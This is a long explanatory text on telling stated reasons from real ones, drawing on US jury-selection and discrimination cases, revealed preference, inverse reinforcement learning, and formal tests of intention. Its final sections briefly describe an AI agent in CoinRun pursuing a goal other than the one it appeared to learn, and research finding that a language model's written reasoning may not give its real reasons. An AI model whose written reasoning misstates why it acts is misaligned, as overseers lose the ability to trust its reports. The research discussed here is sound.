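A reason can also remain good evidence if it is hard to fake. The officer at the arts fund can easily claim that her friend's theatre had the best education programme. But suppose the fund makes her commit to education as her main criterion before she sees any applications, and then apply it to all of them. If she really cares about education, she gives up nothing. If she wants to help her friend, she may have to give the money to another theatre. The commitment is useful evidence because it is harder on a dishonest officer than on an honest one. A rule that every file must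 run to 50 pages would burden everyone, so it would do little to separate the two. The same is true of the extra numbers in the Fed's transcripts, since a member can ask his staff for figures to support whatever he has already decided.

Disagreeing openly with the Chairman seems to carry a risk, and such dissent may have become more informative as it became rarer. But some members gain from looking independent. Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that regional presidents in particular sometimes went against what the public expected because doing so could make them seem better informed, and that publicity increased this temptation. An investigator therefore has to ask what a particular member stood to lose by dissenting.

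Even independent records add up slowly if each one is weak. At a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the auditor would need 16 independent explanations to match one that used to give her a ratio of 6. She is unlikely to find 16 such explanations, because officers who expect the same audit will copy phrases from one another.

An investigator will usually learn more about an officer's reasons from records kept for some other purpose. If the computer system shows that the officer drafted the award letter two days before the assessors sent in their scores, then the scores can't have been her reason, however well she writes about them in the file. She didn't expect anyone to look at the date, so she had no motive to disguise it. After the first disciplinary hearing that uses such a date as evidence, other officers will wait for the scores before they draft the letter.

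## How do courts decide whether a stated reason is the real one?

Some acts are lawful or unlawful depending only on the reason behind them. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for being late or for no reason at all, but not for joining a union or for being black. The dismissal letter can be the same in every case. A court, unlike a historian, has to reach a verdict, so if the evidence fits both motives equally well, the side with the burden of proof loses.

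American courts have tested stated reasons most often in jury selection. Lawyers on both sides may remove a limited number of prospective jurors with "peremptory" strikes, which traditionally needed no explanation. Prosecutors often used them to keep black people off the juries of black defendants. For two decades a defendant could prove this only by showing a pattern across earlier cases. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) the Supreme Court let defendants rely on their own trial, and it set out three steps:

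1. The defendant points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck a juror because of race, such as strikes against four of the five black jurors.
2. The prosecutor gives a reason other than race.
3. The judge hears the defence's reply and decides whether that was the actual reason or a pretext, a stated reason offered to hide the real one.

A lawyer can easily supply a reason for striking a juror. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man from the jury for his long, unkempt hair. The Supreme Court held that a reason need not be persuasive or even plausible to pass step two, so almost everything depends on how the judge then decides whether it is genuine. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Batson*, had predicted that prosecutors would easily think of neutral reasons and that judges would struggle to tell whether they were genuine. He wanted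 to abolish peremptory strikes.

### The prosecution's file in Foster v. Chatman

In 1987 a Georgia jury sentenced Timothy Foster, a young black man, to death for murdering an elderly white woman. The prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, had struck all four black people who remained in the jury pool. He gave 11 reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett and eight for striking Eddie Hood, and the Georgia courts accepted them.

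Foster later used the state's open-records law to obtain the prosecution's file. Someone had highlighted the names of black jurors in green on four copies of the jury list. A handwritten list headed "definite NO's" had six names, starting with those of the five black jurors who had qualified. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the US Supreme Court compared the file, the questionnaires and the trial transcript with what Lanier had told the judge.

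Lanier had said that he was still undecided about Garrett on the morning of jury selection, and that he struck her only because the judge excused another black juror, Shirley Powell, which left him with a spare strike. But Garrett was already on the list of "definite NO's". Georgia admitted that one of the two prosecutors had written that list. Many of Lanier's other reasons were no more credible.

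| Juror | Reason Lanier gave | What the Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett | She was divorced | He accepted three of the four divorced white jurors |
| Garrett | She was too young, at 34 | He accepted eight white jurors under 36, and one who served was 21 |
| Garrett | The defence had asked her little or nothing about insanity, alcohol or publicity | The defence had asked her a dozen questions on these subjects |
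| Hood | He had a son of about Foster's age | He accepted white jurors with sons of 17 and 20 |
| Hood | His son had committed "basically the same" crime as Foster | The son had stolen hubcaps |
| Hood | Three white members of his church had left the pool because they opposed the death penalty | One was pregnant, one had already decided that Foster was guilty, and one had given unclear answers |

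Lanier also changed his main reason. Before the trial, he said that his only concern about Hood was Hood's son. At a later hearing, he said "the bottom line" was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ. The Court accepted that Lanier might have misspoken once, but it expected at least one of the two reasons to withstand scrutiny, and neither did.

To judge whether a prosecutor struck Marilyn Garrett, a Black prospective juror, because of her race, a court can compare her with white jurors who shared the trait that supposedly disqualified her. This is the nearest substitute for rerunning jury selection with her race changed. The match is never exact. The prosecutor could have objected to the combination of her being young, being divorced and having two jobs, and there may have been no white juror with all three traits. The Supreme Court doesn't require identical jurors, because a prosecutor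 could then defeat any comparison by listing enough reasons.

In the Supreme Court, Georgia offered a new explanation of the file. *Batson* was only months old at the time of jury selection, and Georgia said the prosecutors had collected information about black jurors so that they could answer an accusation of bias. The Court replied that this argument "reeks of afterthought", because nobody had made it in nearly 30 years of litigation. Georgia's explanation would fit the green highlighting fairly well, but it does not fit a list of "definite NO's" that starts with every qualified black juror. It also does not fit an investigator's draft affidavit, which recommended Garrett "if we had to pick a black juror". Someone crossed out that passage before the prosecution filed the affidavit.

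Lanier wrote his reasons for a judge, while the people who marked the lists were writing for colleagues. But most of the comparisons in the table rest on questionnaires and transcripts that existed in 1987, and those comparisons had not persuaded the Georgia courts. The file probably mattered mainly because it made an innocent explanation of them much harder to believe.

### Counting strikes in Flowers v. Mississippi

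In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court had no such file and inferred a prosecutor's motive for striking a juror mainly from what he had done. The prosecutor, Doug Evans, tried Curtis Flowers six times for the murder of four people in Winona, Mississippi. Over the trials for which jurors' race was recorded, Evans had tried to strike 41 of the 42 black jurors he could have struck.

At the sixth trial there were 26 prospective jurors, six of them black, and Evans used five of his six strikes on black jurors. Had he drawn six names from a hat, the probability of striking at least five of the six black jurors would have been

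(6 × 20 + 1) / 230,230 ≈ 1 in 1,900

where 230,230 is the number of ways to choose six people from 26. This makes chance a very poor explanation, but nobody claimed that Evans had struck jurors at random. Flowers is black and came from a well-known local family. Black jurors might have been more likely to know his relatives, and any prosecutor would worry about jurors who did. The Court therefore needed evidence that could distinguish race from acquaintance.

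The Court found some of its evidence in the prosecution's questions to jurors. The prosecution asked the five black jurors it struck 145 questions, and the 11 white jurors who served only 12. Concern about jurors' connections to the case does not fully explain the difference, because Evans showed little interest in the same connections among white jurors. Pamela Chesteen, a white bank employee, knew 31 people involved and several members of Flowers's family, but the prosecution asked her no individual questions about them. The Court warned that a prosecutor can use lopsided questioning to "paper the record". If he questions only black jurors closely, he will find reasons to strike only black jurors and will have few answers from white jurors to compare with theirs.

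The Court then looked in detail at the strike of Carolyn Wright, who strongly favoured the death penalty and had a relative who was a prison guard. Evans said he struck her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Wright had some connection to 34 people in the case, but the prosecution accepted the white jurors Chesteen and Bobby Lester, who had connections to 31 and 27. Evans also said that Wright had worked with Flowers's sister, which was false.

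Seven of the nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. They relied on the earlier trials, the five strikes, the questioning and the comparison with white jurors, and said they didn't need to decide whether any one of these would have been enough. Justice Samuel Alito agreed but wrote that he would probably have accepted the same reasons from another prosecutor in an ordinary case. His position follows from treating the earlier trials as a guide to how probable a racial motive was before anyone examined Wright's case.

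Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, rejected that starting point. He counted 49 of the 50 earlier strikes as race-neutral, although Mississippi's own Supreme Court had found discrimination in all 15 strikes at the third trial. He also thought any competent lawyer would have struck Wright, whom the furniture store had once sued over a debt. The lawsuit gave Evans a reason to strike her, and many lawyers might have struck her for it, but the question was whether Evans acted on that reason.

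Evans also prosecuted Terry Pitchford, a black teenager whose accomplice killed a shopkeeper during a robbery. Evans struck four of the five black jurors in the pool. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi man on death row*, he had written "W" and "B" beside the names on his jury list. He said one juror had come back late from a break, two had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and one was, like Pitchford, a young unmarried father. The trial judge called each reason race-neutral without deciding whether it was Evans's real reason.

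The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) that the judge had skipped step three, and that the state courts had unreasonably treated Pitchford as having given up his objection. The defence must get the chance to argue that the stated reasons were not the real ones. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, saying that Pitchford's lawyers had never tried to compare jurors during jury selection and that one of them had later said so. The Court enforced the procedure but did not decide what Evans's real reasons were.

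### The list of acceptable reasons

Once prosecutors knew that a judge would examine their reasons for striking jurors, some prepared reasons in advance. The UNC School of Government's *Basics of Batson Challenges* (2025) quotes a ruling by North Carolina's Supreme Court on what it called a "cheat sheet", titled "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives". The state's association of district attorneys was still using it in training sessions in 1995.

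Russell Tucker's lawyers argued that prosecutors had used the sheet at his murder trial in 1996. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death Row Prisoner Alleges North Carolina Prosecutors Used Racist Training Document*, they pointed to three matching phrases: "monosyllabic" answers, "body language" and no "stake in the community".

Some of the prosecutor's reasons in Tucker's case were plainly sound. According to the transcript quoted in *State v. Tucker* (2023), he told one juror, Debra Banner, to wake up, and she answered that she had warned him about mornings. Another juror, Wayne Mills, had denied a criminal conviction that the prosecution had already found. But the prosecutor added that Banner had little stake in the community, because she did not own her home or vote, and that Mills gave monosyllabic answers. North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled against Tucker because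 he had raised his claim too late. It also said that merely possessing the handout did not suggest a racial motive. The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, reports that Justice Phil Berger Jr. thought it defied "logic and common sense" that prosecutors would use a training document to evade *Batson*.

The court was right that an honest prosecutor might pick up phrases from a course he had attended, so a matching phrase doesn't prove pretext. But by Goodhart's law, the sheet makes the phrase much less useful as evidence of honesty. Reasons such as body language are especially convenient for hiding a motive, because the transcript rarely contains anything to check them against.

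Results from North Carolina suggest that the test caught very few racially motivated strikes. The Death Penalty Information Center cites a study of more than 7,400 jurors in 173 capital cases, in which prosecutors struck black jurors at about twice the rate of others. Berger called the study "fatally flawed", but Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien, who conducted it, had adjusted for factors such as jurors' reservations about the death penalty, and a large difference remained. Such a study can't identify which strikes were racial. But the state's appellate courts had decided 114 cases on the merits by 2016, and had never found a violation where the prosecutor gave a reason for striking a minority juror. If courts accept every reason, their acceptance is no evidence that any particular reason was real.

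*Policing Jury Discrimination in North Carolina* (Coward, 2023) dates a change in the state Supreme Court's approach to about 2020. In *State v. Clegg* (2022), for instance, the court threw out a conviction because both of the prosecutor's reasons for striking a black juror failed. The court decided *Tucker* after elections changed its membership.

### Judging how the strike looks

In 2018 Washington State's Supreme Court adopted General Rule 37, which requires a judge to refuse a lawyer's strike of a potential juror if an "objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it. The judge doesn't have to determine the lawyer's motive. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries. It therefore addresses a problem that *Batson* largely doesn't, which is that a lawyer can sincerely deny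 that race influenced him and still be wrong.

The rule also lists reasons that judges must presume invalid because they have long been associated with discrimination. These include distrusting the police, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, being close to someone with a conviction, and having a child outside marriage. Evans's reasons for striking at least two of the jurors in Pitchford's case would therefore have been presumed invalid in Washington. A lawyer who wants to strike a juror for sleeping or having a bad attitude must point out the behaviour so that the judge and the other side can check it. The complaint about Banner's nap would probably have passed this test, but an uncorroborated remark about body language would not.

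California's legislature passed a similar law, AB 3070, in 2020, and courts have applied it to criminal trials since 2022. It sets a higher bar, requiring a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see race, sex, religion or another protected characteristic as a factor. The law defines this as more than a mere possibility but less than a 50% chance. It also lists more suspect reasons, though a lawyer can still justify one with clear and convincing evidence.

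Washington's rule has changed some verdicts. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because an objective observer could have seen race as a factor in two strikes. It didn't need to find that the prosecutor had lied. There is much less evidence about whether either reform has changed who sits on juries. Many courts don't record jurors' race, and even in *Flowers* the justices had no information about the race of the people in the jury pool at the fifth trial.

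Critics object that these rules punish innocent lawyers. A prosecutor may believe that someone who distrusts the police will doubt a police witness, and would strike a white juror for the same reason. "Could" is also a low standard, because an observer could see race in almost any strike against a minority juror. The usual reply is that a mistake does little harm, since the lawyer only has to accept a juror whom the judge already considers fit to serve. This seems right for jury selection, but it would not justify dismissing or punishing someone over how a decision looked. Lawyers can also learn to avoid the listed reasons, as they once learned to use the training sheet. Arizona went further and abolished peremptory strikes from 2022, as Marshall had wanted.

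### Pretext and mixed motives at work

Judges in employment cases look for the employer's motive. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the worker presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the worker tries to show that this reason is a pretext. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts may not demand extra evidence at the first step from workers who belong to a majority group.

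In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation, but does not have to. A manager could have invented a story about poor sales to hide a personal grudge, and acting on a grudge is unfair but often legal.

Managers can also have two motives. Suppose one dismisses a woman both because she is often late and because she is a woman. Since 1991 federal law has let her win by proving that her sex was a "motivating factor", though the employer can avoid paying damages by showing that it would have dismissed her anyway. If she claims age discrimination instead, she has to prove that the employer would have kept her if not for her age. Under this stricter, counterfactual test, an employer who did act on prejudice can still win if her lateness alone would have led to the dismissal. So courts can decide such cases without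 naming a single real reason, and a later section discusses whether there always is one.

### Reasons for official decisions

Government bodies make the inquiry harder, because several officials may have shaped a decision. The Supreme Court listed useful evidence in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), after a mostly white Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for housing that would probably have been racially mixed. Judges should consider:

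- whether the decision falls more heavily on one race
- the history of earlier official decisions
- the events leading up to this one
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the considerations that normally decide such cases
- minutes, reports and statements from the time.

The Court said that officials themselves should testify only in extraordinary cases. It also said the timing would be suspicious if a town that had always allowed apartments on a site suddenly banned them when it heard of plans for integrated housing. Arlington Heights won because it had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and had followed its normal procedure. If the evidence had shown that race was one of its motives, the village could still have tried to prove that it would have made the same decision without that motive.

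Courts are also wary of reasons supplied after the event. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), they have judged a federal agency's decision on the grounds it gave when it acted, and have not accepted better arguments its lawyers offer later. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court said that a prosecutor must "stand or fall on the plausibility of the reasons he gives". By the time of a lawsuit, lawyers know which explanation would win and can choose it whatever the original motive was. The rule will sometimes exclude a true reason that nobody wrote down, but officials can avoid this by recording their reasons when they act.

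Wilbur Ross, the Trump administration's Secretary of Commerce, said in March 2018 that he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. During the lawsuit that followed, the government added more than 12,000 pages to the record of his decision. They showed that Ross had begun work on the question soon after taking office in 2017, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff had looked for another department to request the question and had tried two offices that dealt with immigration, without success. The Justice Department asked for it only after Ross contacted the Attorney General, and then refused to meet census officials who thought they had a better way to supply the data.

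In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by four other justices, concluded that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's voting-rights reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived". Roberts accepted that the reason would have been good enough if it had been genuine, and that officials may have unstated motives as well as stated ones. But the only reason Ross gave did not explain his decision. The order of events is strong evidence of this, because someone who wanted data for the Voting Rights Act would have had little reason to ask immigration officials first. Roberts did not identify Ross's real reason, and he could reject the stated one without doing so. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate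 reason, and he feared that many similar challenges would follow. The administration dropped the citizenship question within weeks.

The Court was less willing to infer a hidden motive in *Mullin v. Doe* (25 June 2026), which let the government end Haitians' protected immigration status. The plaintiffs cited President Trump's statements about Haitians as evidence that racial hostility had been a motivating factor. *Federal Judges Split on Whether The Supreme Court Legalized Racism* (Dennie, 2026), a sharply critical commentary, quotes Alito's reply for the majority that the statements expressed "policy views that could rest on race-neutral justifications". Dennie objects that he let a merely possible innocent reason outweigh strong evidence of a racist one.

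She has a point about the wording, because almost any statement could rest on an innocent reason, and the likelihood ratio is a better test. A defender of the ruling could answer that even openly hostile remarks show only that a president had a motive, which the plaintiffs still had to connect to this decision. *Arlington Heights* lets judges look for that connection in the timing and procedure as well as the remarks.

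Lower courts have disagreed about what *Mullin* requires. Dennie counts four cases in the seven weeks after the decision in which the government relied on it against people from other countries who had the same protected status. Judges refused to follow it in two of them. In a case about Somalis, Judge Allison Burroughs found "a strong case" that officials had made racist statements, but she ruled for the government because the evidence was no stronger than what the Supreme Court had found insufficient for the Haitians.

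## Can behaviour alone show what an agent wants?

A court can usually test a reason that someone has stated, but economists and computer scientists have often tried to infer what a person wants from her behaviour alone.

### What consistent choices establish

Suppose a woman can afford either cake or fruit and buys the cake. Economists would say she has revealed a preference for cake. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) describe this approach as inferring preferences from observed choices instead of taking them as given.

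One purchase shows little about what someone wants, but many purchases may form a consistent pattern. Someone who picks cherries over blueberries and blueberries over strawberries should also pick cherries over strawberries. If all her choices are consistent in this way, an economist can rank the options and use the ranking to predict choices he has not seen her make. If her choices are inconsistent, no fixed ranking explains them all.

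A person's choices may suggest that she ranks cherries highest, but the ranking doesn't show why. Her choices also depend on what she believes. In the standard economic model, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes it in *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory*, people choose the highest-ranked option among those they believe to be available. A man who orders something other than pie may still like pie more. He may wrongly think the pie contains nuts, or he may have pointed at the wrong line of the menu. His order alone doesn't distinguish these cases from a dislike of pie.

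Critics say that this reliance on beliefs defeats the purpose of an approach that was supposed to need only choices. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that it does not. The dispute is partly about whether preferences are more than patterns in behaviour, and Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, maintain that they are. A café owner forecasting pie sales can ignore the dispute, but an investigator who wants to know why the man refused the pie has to find out about the nuts.

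### Computing a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching someone do it. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each outcome a value, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, set out this problem in 2000. It began by describing every reward function that fits a given pattern of behaviour.

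There are usually many. To check whether a reward function fits, an observer adds up the rewards that would follow from each possible action, counting later ones for less. The function fits if, in every situation,

value of the action the agent takes ≥ value of any other action

If an agent values nothing, every reward is zero and no action is better than any other, so whatever the agent does is consistent with that reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no amount of further observation can rule it out.

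Some of the other ambiguity is harmless. An agent that values four places at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point differ. But Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square called x. It may want only x, or it may also want another square, y, less strongly and prefer routes to x that pass through y. An observer can find out by moving the walls. In their example, the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

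This also gives a rough idea of how much the agent wants y, but only if the observer knows how patient the agent is. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 20%, and the agent prefers y at four steps to x at 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x. If the agent is more patient, and each step reduces the value by only 10%, then y must be worth at least about 48% as much as x.

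Amin and Singh prove that an observer who could freely redesign the environment could recover an agent's reward function to any precision, apart from its units. The observer would first find the places the agent likes most and least, then offer it a choice between each remaining place and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent switched its choice. If it switches when the gamble has a 70% chance of the place it likes most, the remaining place is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

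In their simulations, an observer could only add or remove walls in a grid of 100 squares. The most valuable square was worth 10, and even the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), also uses many tasks and aims to infer rewards that carry over to new ones.

### The cake, the fruit and the habit

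These methods assume that the agent pursues its rewards perfectly, which people don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things. One is a reward function, R. The other is a planner, p, which is whatever turns wants into actions, including the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. Together they produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

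p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. The observer still can't work out the agent's reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.

Take the woman who always picks cake over fruit. At least three pairs explain her choice.

| What she wants | How she plans | What she picks |
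|---|---|---|
| Cake | She picks what she wants most | Cake |
| Fruit | She picks what she wants least | Cake |
| Nothing | She picks cake by habit | Cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann extend each of these to a person's entire behaviour. In their version of wanting cake, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. On this version, if she misreads a timetable and waits an hour for a bus, she wanted to wait. In the perverse version, the reward is -1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the version without wants, every reward is 0 and the planner is a list of what she does. They call these pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

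A sensible investigator would want to dismiss these pairs as contrived, and to prefer the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then argue that simplicity doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can apply one to the other and obtain the policy. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.
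2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 if not". So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
3. Reversing both the planner and the rewards of the true pair adds almost nothing to its length, and leaves the behaviour unchanged. So simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

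They also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, exactly how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why it sways her more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, and change their minds, about what counts as irrational. The proofs have a gap too, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone who already knew the true pair could invent a language in which it is a single symbol. The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify what someone wants.

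In everyday life, an investigator could test whether the woman picks cake by habit by offering her stale cake. If she still takes it, habit looks more likely. This test can't rule out the degenerate pair without wants, because her reaction to stale cake is already on the list of what she does. That pair can fit any result, but only once somebody knows the result, so it is useless for prediction. An observer who knows the whole policy doesn't need the pair for prediction either, since every pair in the table predicts the same behaviour.

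The difference matters to someone who wants to do something for her. A friend choosing a present would buy cake in the first case and fruit in the second, and in the third either would do. An AI system that acts on people's behalf is in the friend's position. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that if any reward function could be the right one, whatever the system does may fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

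Their most realistic example shows how opposite aims, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same move. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only four tens can beat her hand, and she matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a worse hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens.

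If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, though only if the labels in the code mean what they seem to mean. An observer could also watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. If she bets when she is certain to win, she presumably wants the money, unless she is trying to lose and failing.

### What assumptions about error add

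That assumption is modest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge one another's wants all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. Their result is therefore compatible with knowing what someone wants, but an investigator has to add something to the behavioural evidence, and even a modest assumption can help a great deal.

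The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, and make more mistakes when the options are close. If c and f are the values of cake and fruit to the woman, then

P(cake) = e^(βc) / (e^(βc) + e^(βf))

where β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. If she takes cake nine times out of ten, β(c − f) is about 2.2. As long as β is positive, she must prefer cake. If β were negative, the same choices would mean that she prefers fruit, so assuming that it is positive removes the perverse reading. The strength of her preference remains uncertain. She may want cake a lot and choose carelessly, or want it slightly more than fruit and choose with care.

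This model fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the observer takes the mistake for a preference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman therefore inferred people's preferences and biases together. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the biases covered in that paper include planning only a short way ahead and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting.

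Suppose a woman orders fruit when she has to choose her lunch a day in advance, but takes cake when she chooses in the canteen. Cake gives her 6 units of pleasure when she eats it and 10 units of discomfort the next day, while fruit gives her neither. If she discounts each by dividing it by one plus the number of days until she feels it, then in the canteen cake is worth 6/1 − 10/2 = 1, so she takes it. A day earlier it was worth 6/2 − 10/3 ≈ −0.3, so she ordered fruit. Her wants have not changed, but an observer who assumed that she discounts every day's delay by the same percentage would have to conclude that they had, or that she was choosing almost at random.

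But the computer can give this explanation only because somebody included hyperbolic discounting in the model. She may instead order fruit in advance because a colleague collects the orders and she wants to look healthy. If the model leaves out that motive, the computer will attribute her behaviour to impatience.

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal more about what an agent wants than decisions made with certainty. A doctor who is certain of the diagnosis will treat sick patients and send healthy ones home, however she weighs the two possible mistakes. If she is unsure, and starts to treat once the chance of illness reaches 20%, an observer can infer that she considers missing an illness four times as bad as treating a healthy person. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that such trade-offs are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain,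 and that observers can identify them even from people who do not decide optimally. The method assumes, however, that the doctor regards both outcomes as mistakes, and a doctor might also start at 20% because she earns a fee for each treatment.

### Which ambiguities matter in a new situation

An observer doesn't always need to know exactly what an agent wants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds, and whether the differences between those functions matter for a given purpose.

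Differences in units never affect what an agent will do, and neither does a bonus for entering a state if the agent loses the same amount on leaving it. For example, one hiker may gain a point for every metre she climbs and lose one for every metre she descends, while another doesn't care about height. If they care equally about everything else, they will choose the same routes, because the points depend only on where a route starts and ends. (The mathematical version adjusts for discounting, and the total then depends only on the starting point.) An observer can't tell the hikers apart by their routes, but he can predict both equally well.

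Other differences don't show in behaviour until circumstances change. Suppose a woman uses a vending machine with two buttons. The left one delivers cake half the time and nothing the other half, and the right one always delivers fruit, which is worth 4 to her. She always presses the left one. Perhaps cake is worth 10 to her and an empty tray nothing, so a press is worth 5 on average. Or perhaps she enjoys the gamble, and a press is worth 5 whatever comes out. Both explanations fit her behaviour as long as the machine works this way.

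Now the machine jams, and the left button delivers nothing. If she wanted cake, she will switch to fruit once she realises this. If she enjoyed pressing the button regardless of the result, she will carry on. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can explain all of someone's behaviour in one environment and still give arbitrary values to her actions in a new environment, wherever those actions have different results. The proof applies when rewards can depend on what an action leads to, as they do here.

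Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something that the other leaves open, much as historians rely on consilience. Most kinds of data from a single environment have similar gaps, though, so watching someone in several environments is likely to help more. Mistakes can also be informative. Someone who never errs when comparing options reveals only how she ranks them, but if she errs more often when two options are close in value, her errors also reveal how far apart they are. All of this depends on the observer having the right model of how people choose, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour rarely fits the standard models perfectly.

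### Fixing an outcome to see whether the agent still acts

An investigator can change an agent's situation deliberately, rather than wait for a chance event such as a machine jamming. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base a formal definition of intention on such changes in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome.

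In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth 60 to him and the insurance pays 100, so he gains 40. If he could have had the insurance money without a fire, he would have gained 100 by leaving the garage alone, so he would not have lit the fire. He therefore intended to get the money. If Alice's car was going to be destroyed anyway, he would still have gained nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he would still have lit the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

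The definition also covers overlapping reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest sets of outcomes that, if she got them without giving, would make keeping the money just as good as donating it. Each of her three aims belongs to such a set, but the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not.

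These calculations require knowing what Bob and Alice value. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour, in which the investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained an AI system on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of it, the system still ran to the right-hand end. So getting the coin did not fully explain its behaviour, though it had seemed to during training. A system trained with the coin in many different places did change course to collect it, which is evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

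Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely test AI agents this way, because very different processes can produce the same result. They cite a simple controller for walking robots that repeats a fixed rhythm and ignores its sensors. It performed about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers did much worse, while the simple one performed as before.

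Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent would respond optimally to every possible change and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The test needs this assumption about how the agent plans, because an agent that wanted the opposite of everything Bob wanted in the example, and always chose the actions that served its own wants worst, would respond to every change exactly as he does.

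The test can also give the wrong result when someone has a backup reason, as the woman who vacuums at seven may have. Suppose she is thinking only of her busy day, but would vacuum even a clean floor to annoy the neighbour. She would then stop only if the floor were clean and the neighbour already annoyed, so the test would count both outcomes as intended, even though spite played no part in her original plan.

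Checking every combination of outcomes is also impractical, and the investigator has to understand the situation as the agent does. It is often hard to fix one outcome without changing anything else. Telling someone that she will get what she wants may also alert her to something she hadn't noticed, or make her care about something new. Ward and colleagues ran into this problem with the language model GPT-4. A sentence they meant only to fix an outcome may also have changed what the model recognised in the request or which of its goals took priority.

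## Does an AI model's written reasoning say why it acted?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text gave a model's real reasons, an investigator could read them instead of working them out from its behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) argue against presenting written reasoning as a way to understand the model. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using such reasoning presented it this way.

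### How a model writes its reasoning

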